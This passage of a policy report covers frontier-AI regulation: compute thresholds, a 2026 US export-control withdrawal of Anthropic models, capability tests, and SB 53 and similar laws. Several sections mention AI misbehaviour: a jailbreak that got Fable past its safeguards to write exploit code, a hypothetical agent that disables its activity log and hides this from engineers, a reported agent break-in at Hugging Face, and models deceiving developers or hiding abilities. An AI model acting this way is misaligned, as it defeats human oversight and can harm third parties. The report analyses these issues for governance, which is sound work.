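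Other gaps are harder to close. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing models in such ways can save up to 90% of the compute. If Tarn spent 5 × 10^24 operations on a distilled model, it could have the abilities of one that took 5 × 10^25 from scratch. The compute counted under the law would be half the EU's threshold instead of five times it. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend adjusting the count for such savings, but this would replace a simple sum with a dispute about how much each method saved.

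Ball and Ramakrishnan's hardest case is automated research. Suppose a model above the threshold discovers a design that needs only a twentieth of the compute. A developer could then match the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations using only 5 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds. The new model might discover a design that needs even less compute, and so on. A law could cover every descendant of a covered model, but then someone would have to decide how much of each discovery came from the model and how much from the engineers who worked with it.

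I wouldn't abandon thresholds over the definitional questions alone, since tax authorities routinely answer comparable questions about income. Inference compute and automated research are more serious problems, because they would make even a perfectly measured compute total a poor guide to what a model can do.

### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of thresholds mostly accept that compute is a rough measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends it as a way to choose which models to examine more closely. Tests of dangerous abilities are more relevant than a compute total, but they are also slower, more expensive and easier to dispute, so it makes sense to decide first which models need them.

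Mistakes made by a filter cost less if someone can correct them. A harmless model above the EU's line costs its maker some testing and an argument with the Commission. A dangerous model below the line is a bigger problem, and there the Commission's power to designate matters most. SB 1047's final version had a stricter trigger but fewer ways to correct it:

| | SB 1047, final version | EU AI Act |
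|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | More than 10^25 operations |
| Exit for a harmless model above it | None | Show that the model lacks the capabilities |
| Entry for a dangerous model below it | None, except for large-scale fine-tuning of a covered model | Designation by the Commission |
| Updates | An agency resets the compute figure yearly from 2027 | The Commission changes the figure when necessary |

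The EU's threshold also covers far more models than California's. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10^25 and none known to be above 10^26. There is no reliable public count for late 2026, partly because leading developers often keep their training compute secret. The AI Office sent questions to 30 or more companies, but that figure can't be used to estimate the number of models above the threshold, since many of those companies may have no model with systemic risk.

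A fixed compute threshold will cover more models as computing gets cheaper, including many that are well behind the best. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that regulators with few technical staff would then spend their time on the wrong companies. Erben and colleagues propose reviewing the threshold regularly. Raising it would exempt older models, but also efficient new ones that perform as well as any model above it.

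### Regulating companies by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the law to companies. Their sample text defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They treat the amount as an illustration, and a legislature could count only spending on computing.

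US regulators approve drugs one at a time because a pill doesn't change after it leaves the factory. They regulate many financial firms as institutions because a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. A chatbot whose developer keeps changing it is more like a bank's product than a drug.

This approach also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Suppose Tarn adjusts its chatbot every two weeks, adds a search tool, and combines it with a second model. Under a rule about models, Tarn's lawyers would have to decide which of these changes created a new model. A rule about companies could require Tarn to report regularly on any dangerous capabilities it had found, and to report major decisions in between. It could also cover problems that aren't specific to any model, such as a spy on the staff or the theft of a secret training method.

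A company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few developers at the frontier, the split would be obvious. SB 1047 similarly directed courts to disregard a corporate structure that a developer had designed to avoid liability.

Their trigger also has definitional problems. The sample text counts spending on models meant to show reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", which is harder to apply than a count of operations, and companies have some freedom in deciding which expenses to call research. Spending is also only a proxy for danger. A company could be covered for spending $2 billion on mediocre models, while a small team with a better method would not be. Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a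 mixed law that would cover all the risky activities of any developer that had trained at least one model above 10^26 operations. This would keep some of the problems of measuring compute, but Tarn could no longer avoid the law by using a smaller model for its riskiest work.

The most serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies far behind the frontier. If a firm that spends $50 million a year can build a model that helps people make biological weapons, a $1 billion trigger will miss it. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede they have no very good answer. They suggest strengthening critical infrastructure against attack, and they doubt that strict limits on possessing such models would work without close international cooperation. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission could cover that firm by designating its model, but it would first have to find out what the model can do.

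## Government power to hold back a model for what it can do

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, three days after their release. The government judged the models' ability directly instead of estimating it from compute, and acted without waiting for an attack. No AI statute gave it this power, so it relied on export controls, which restrict sending sensitive goods and technology abroad.

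### Voluntary access before release

In April, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model was far better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave it only to selected organizations, to help them secure their software. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) traces the president's executive order on advanced AI to that announcement. An early draft of the order reportedly asked developers to share models with the government for up to 90 days before release. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) says the White House withdrew the draft on May 21, after the president reportedly worried that it would hinder US companies competing with Chinese ones.

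The final order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), followed on June 2. It directs the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to build a classified test of hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", selected organizations that get early access. Many summaries instead describe the 30 days as running up to the public release, which comes later.

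The order says it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the president could not have created a licensing system anyway without a supporting statute.

### The legal power behind the letter

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of security partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company received a letter from the government on June 12 that required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way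 to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that a particular export needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that such letters are fairly routine for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

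Mayer Brown considers this use of both powers new. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over a network was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks it. The regulation on military intelligence applies to specific countries, but the letter covered all foreigners.

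An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The customer had few other arguments available because the 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the statute that ordinarily governs judicial review of agencies. The government has since withdrawn the controls, so the court may have nothing left to decide.

### What the government knew

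In the letter, which Reuters saw, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the danger that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said that the letter gave no specifics and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

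Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest public account of that evidence. Researchers at Amazon had found a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards. Fable then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If this account is right, the gap Amazon found in Fable's safeguards gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

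Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government has published no evaluation to compare with it. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official attributed the decision instead to how the company had responded to the problem. By that account, the decision was partly about Anthropic's conduct, although its legal basis was the danger of the technology.

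On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether other public models had the same capability, whether the Commerce Department had tested them against the same standard, and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the fault first (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act prescribes for emerging technologies. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026).

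### The return of Fable and the wait for GPT-5.6

On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter as saying that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

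The underlying model was the same, but Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more innocent coding requests. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to future models and to tell them quickly about serious bypasses. The department lifted its capability rule after the company changed its safeguards and its process.

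Also on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) puts the group at about 20 companies, all approved by the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) accepts the limit as a short-term step but says such a process should not become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad release on July 8.

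Nobody had ordered OpenAI to wait, but a company that has just watched a rival lose its best products will not treat a request as optional. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system because the government now sets the standard, helps choose the first users and approves the public release. The delay to GPT-5.6 lasted only 12 days, but Conner worries that nothing would have stopped the government from making it longer, or from favoring a competitor or a political party when choosing early users.

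The administration finished its voluntary framework in August without publishing it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) points out that outsiders still don't know which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Officials were still withholding it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Semafor suggests a more innocent explanation, that there is not yet much of a method to disclose.

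### How to measure a dangerous ability

A typical test of hacking ability measures how often a model can break into flawed programs. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, on the Chromium and Firefox browsers. The model found bugs and some parts of an attack, but did not produce a complete one on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "critical" level in its safety policy, but acknowledged that no benchmark covers every way of using a model or combining it with other tools.

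An assessment of a model's hacking ability can also depend on which skill is measured. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

A low score can mislead because an attacker may try more often than the tester did. Suppose Tarn's model breaks into a certain type of server in 2% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. A tester who makes 10 attempts has an 18% chance of seeing at least one success, so will probably report that the model can't do it. An attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 98% chance of getting in.

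The model's safeguards raise a separate problem. Tested without them, Fable and Mythos are equally dangerous. Tested with them, Fable is as dangerous as the best method of getting around them, which the tester may not have found. Anthropic says that full protection against such methods, known as jailbreaks, is probably impossible, so a government that withdrew a model over any jailbreak would have to withdraw them all. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a severity scale based on four questions:

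- How far does the jailbreak take the user beyond tools that are already available?
- How many different kinds of attack does it enable?
- How much skill and effort does an attack still require?
- How easily can someone find or obtain the technique?

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first question. A government using this scale would have to compare each model with its rivals, and the score would change whenever a rival released something new. The same ability could justify a restriction in June but not in December, even though it would be no less useful to an attacker.

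A test result also goes out of date when the developer changes the model. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* recommends combining tests of dangerous abilities with checks for later training, attention to how a company releases the model, and incident reports. The June order keeps the test classified, which prevents developers from training a model to pass it but also prevents them from predicting the result and outsiders from checking it. The Federation of American Scientists notes another weakness, which is that the NSA's director can both set the standard and decide which models meet it.

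### Removing the ability from the model

A developer can try not to create a dangerous ability, instead of guarding it afterward. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reduced the improvement between models by about a sixth.

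That cut is more useful than it looks if an attack has many steps. If an attack takes five steps, each as hard as a task on the test, the chance that all five succeed at the first try falls from 61% to 35%. An attacker who can retry failed steps loses much less. The model's remaining ability probably comes from ordinary programming skill, so a developer could remove far more of it only by making the model worse at programming.

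Moonshot published the model's weights in November, so anyone with enough computing power can now train it further. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that later training can restore abilities a developer has limited and remove the kind of safeguard that persuaded the government to release Fable. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of the weights once they are published, so export controls are then of little use. The administration's framework also leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and depends on cooperation that Chinese companies have little reason to offer. Kimi K2.7, which matched Fable on the tasks in the Amazon report, stayed available throughout June.

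### A limit based on perplexity

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, so reaching a capability would trigger a duty about process. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

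To calculate it, a tester shows the model a text one token at a time and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a cap on ability would set a minimum perplexity.

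Perplexity has advantages for a regulator. It takes little compute to calculate, requires no judgment about what counts as a successful attack, and measures the improvement in prediction that regulators can only forecast from a compute threshold. But it is a strange measure of human ability. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that people were worse at predicting the next token than fairly small models, which could not do most human jobs.

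Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that a perplexity limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. That training rewards a model for completing tasks. It can make the model a much better programmer or hacker without making it better at predicting text, so a company near the limit would have a strong incentive to use more of it.

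A developer could game a perplexity limit by making every prediction less confident without changing which token ranks first. If the probability of each correct token in a text fell from 1/2 to 1/4, the perplexity would double from 2 to 4, but a model that always chose its top-ranked token would still write exactly the same answers. Inspectors could catch this if they could examine the model, but then they could also test it for dangerous abilities directly. Perplexity might serve as one warning sign among several, but Kaplan's objections are strong enough to rule it out as the sole basis for a limit.

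### What a blocking statute might require

Anthropic said on June 12 that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Under the company's own draft bill, which Politico published in October, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would need no license. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

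Under that standard, the June withdrawal would almost certainly have failed, since the known evidence was a handful of vulnerabilities that other models could also find. The standard might also protect a much more dangerous model. Suppose a test shows that Tarn's model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, but nobody is known to be trying. The risk is catastrophic, but a judge could reasonably doubt that it is imminent. A capability rule is meant to let the government act before there is an attacker, and requiring imminence would remove much of that advantage.

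In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined broader powers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control.

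Amodei's power to block would apply earlier than the one in the leaked bill, which matters for models that a company uses internally and may never release. It would also be harder to use, because officials can't test a model that doesn't exist yet and would have to rely on its planned compute, its predecessors' results and the developer's forecasts. The waiting period partly avoids this problem, since the government would need to show only that a model was much stronger than the last one, not that it was dangerous.

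The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly an override by Congress. Officials could then act on incomplete evidence without being the only ones to judge it.

### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners' use of it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies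 in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The American letter, by contrast, treated an answer sent to a foreign user as an export, even though the model never left Anthropic's servers. China's draft mainly protects the technology, which a foreign company could copy or build on once the model ran on foreign machines. The draft does little to prevent misuse, which the commerce ministry says is also an aim, because a foreign hacker could keep using a restricted model through its interface. The advantage of the Chinese rule is that a company can keep its foreign customers without checking anyone's nationality, a task Anthropic found impossible in June.

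### Whether code and weights are speech

Publishing a model's weights resembles publishing a text, so a US law that requires permission first may face a First Amendment challenge. The closest precedents come from export controls. In the 1990s the government required a license to put strong encryption software on the internet. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued over an encryption program he had written as a graduate student, and Peter Junger, a law professor, sued because he wanted to post programs for a course.

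In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that source code, the form in which programmers write and read software, is a way of expressing ideas. The panel therefore treated the licensing rules as a prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking. It found them invalid because they gave officials nearly unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and denied applicants a meaningful review in court. The full appeals court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a new decision, so *Bernstein* is not binding. *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a binding decision from another appeals court, also held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it added that code has a function as well as expressing ideas, and that the government may regulate that function under a test milder than strict scrutiny.

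Weights are a harder case than source code because no person writes them and nobody can read an idea in billions of numbers. They are more like the machine-readable form of a program, which the *Bernstein* panel expressly declined to rule on. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and the argument from users' rights may cover weights as well as output. Even if weights are speech, *Junger* suggests that a rule aimed at a model's ability to break into computers has a better chance of being upheld than one aimed at the opinions the model expresses. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026), however, argues that the Supreme Court's rulings have left only a narrow path to controlling open models.

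*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends writing First Amendment protections into any licensing system without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech. The usual protections are clear standards, quick decisions, prompt court review and a burden of proof on the government. The June letter provided none of them. Because Anthropic sold access to its model and kept the weights secret, it would have had a weaker speech claim than Bernstein, but it faced much the same kind of official discretion.

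## Disclosure and safety-framework laws for frontier developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It doesn't give the state the power to hold back a model, which the Commerce Department did in June. The law mostly regulates process, so California can fine a company for a missing document or a broken promise even if the company's model has harmed nobody. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the EU has a voluntary code under which developers produce much the same documents.

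### Which developers SB 53 covers

The enacted text of California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the demanding duties apply to large frontier developers.

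Counting affiliates stops a company from appearing smaller by moving its research into a subsidiary. But a new company could spend $5 billion of investors' money on a training run and still not count as "large" because it had no revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose using annual spending on AI research and development as the trigger instead, which would cover that company.

An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. Lawmakers removed that power, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The updates take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

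### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Nearly every duty in SB 53 refers to "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model, through the way its developer builds, stores, uses or deploys it, will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage or loss above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

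- provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in substantially similar form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

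The single-incident requirement leaves out harm that accumulates one person at a time. If Tarn's chatbot contributed to 400 suicides a year, each would be a separate event, and none would involve a listed act. An attack in which a hacker directs the model at every step also falls outside the second category, however much damage it does, because a human is supervising the model.

### Plans, reports and internal use

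A large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must explain the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and its review before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.

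SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" thresholds and safeguards, but it doesn't set any of the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough. Read literally, it would even let a company write that it uses no outside evaluators.

The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. Tarn could therefore weaken a safeguard on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and explain the change a month later. Outsiders might notice sooner, because Tarn must also publish a second document by the time it releases the model.

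That document is the transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish for each new or substantially modified model. It states the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and gives a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how outside evaluators were involved, and other steps they took under the framework. A company can put all this in its system card, the safety document that developers already tend to publish with a model. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it generally has to describe what it removed and why, and must keep the full text for five years.

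Transparency reports cover only models that a developer makes available to others. A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Its framework must also cover the danger that a model used inside the company gets around its overseers. This duty covers Tarn's overnight agents if Tarn is a large developer and their model is above the threshold. The EU's rules may not cover those agents until the model reaches the market. The public won't see the summaries because the law exempts them from California's public records act.

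SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with the framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt.

### Which incidents a developer must report

A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

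- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

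Only the fourth kind can occur before anyone suffers harm. If a foreign government steals Tarn's weights and only stores them, Tarn has nothing to report. If one of Tarn's agents switches off its own activity log and hides this from the engineers, Tarn must report it only if the deception shows an increase in catastrophic risk, and Tarn is the first to judge whether it does. The 15 days run from discovery, so a company that watches its agents less closely will discover fewer incidents and have less to report. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, has since asked California to add rules, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

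### Whistleblowers and fines

Outsiders can't see most of this, so the law relies partly on employees. It protects those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the Act, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to each person who reports through it, and share the reports with directors each quarter.

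A covered employee can sue if the company punishes them for making a report. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. The engineer who discovers what Tarn's agents did overnight may not be covered, because repairing servers isn't a safety job. California's general whistleblower law would protect that engineer for reporting a violation, but protection is less certain if the danger breaks no law.

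Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" group. A company with $10 billion in revenue would risk the same $1 million per violation in California, compared with up to $300 million under the EU AI Act's 3% limit. The penalty clause doesn't cover smaller frontier developers. They have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the state would need another law, perhaps its general statute on unfair competition, to punish them for not doing so.

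SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own safety plan but gives the state no clear power to reject a weak one. It is stricter than the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, which lets a factory ignore its own plan, but less strict than the US meat rule, under which regulators can punish a meat plant for an inadequate plan.

### New York, Illinois and the EU code

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025. It initially differed a good deal from SB 53, but IAPP's *The new frontier* recounts that an amendment signed in March 2026 brought the two largely into line. The main remaining differences are New York's shorter reporting deadline and higher fines. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* notes that New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. New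 York's fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a law that KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) describes as based on California's and New York's, with additional requirements. The most important of these is an audit. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* presents the three laws as a seemingly coordinated set, in which California requires disclosure, New York adds an oversight office, and Illinois adds the audit.

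The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice applies to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but the duties it helps companies meet are binding under the AI Act. The chapter is more specific than SB 53 about what a plan must contain. Signatories must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They must also report a theft of weights within five days, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

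| Rules | Status | What distinguishes them |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Summaries of internal-use risks; whistleblower protection |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Enacted December 2025, amended March 2026 | 72-hour incident reports; a state oversight office |
| S.B. 315 (Illinois) | Enacted mid-2026 | Audits |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Set list of risks; outside evaluation; detailed reports to the AI Office |

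Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts SB 53, under which most disclosures are public, with the EU's rules, under which they go mainly to regulators. A regulator can ask for details that a company would never publish, but journalists and rival researchers can't check disclosures that only regulators receive.

One document can serve several of these regimes. In an August letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) said it intended to sign the EU code and urged California to avoid inconsistent duties. The framework OpenAI published in May 2026 to satisfy SB 53 uses the same four risks as the code. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well. The federal government has opposed state rules on frontier AI, and a presidential order singles out disclosure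 requirements for scrutiny. The order can't repeal a state law, but it threatens states with lawsuits and the loss of federal money.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the safety plan it had adopted before the law required one. The plan called for special safeguards to stop models with that rating from deceiving their developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

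OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the plan's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report that accompanied the model. OpenAI said that tests and its internal safety group's judgment showed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, but that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

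The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the rule was clear. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) also advertises the model for "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". That may fall short of the autonomy the safety plan refers to, but outsiders have no agreed way to measure it.

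The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and nobody had reported a penalty or court ruling over the release by early December 2026. The statute leaves the central question open because it doesn't say who interprets an ambiguous framework. OpenAI's good faith would help it against a charge of making a misleading statement, but the good-faith exemption doesn't cover the separate duty to comply with the framework. A judge could still treat an honest misreading as a less severe violation.

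The Midas Project made a second set of allegations in September. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that OpenAI promised in its May framework to place each new model in one of three tiers for each of four risks. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra assign no tiers. OpenAI had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework instead, which has no category for loss of control. OpenAI says it is confident it complied and that the new framework explains how its existing practices fit the law.

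This accusation is easier to check than the first because anyone can look for the tiers in the published documents. Even if they are missing, OpenAI could have assigned them privately, in which case it kept its promise to assess the models but may have failed to publish the results. The maximum penalty is $3 million if each release counts as one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier does. The statute has no rule for which count to use.

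California has scrutinized OpenAI more closely since the Hugging Face break-in. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena in the break-in investigation in September and said the office is also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law. However, the caption of the state's later suit over the break-in, the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, cites general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

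### Weak plans and how to check them

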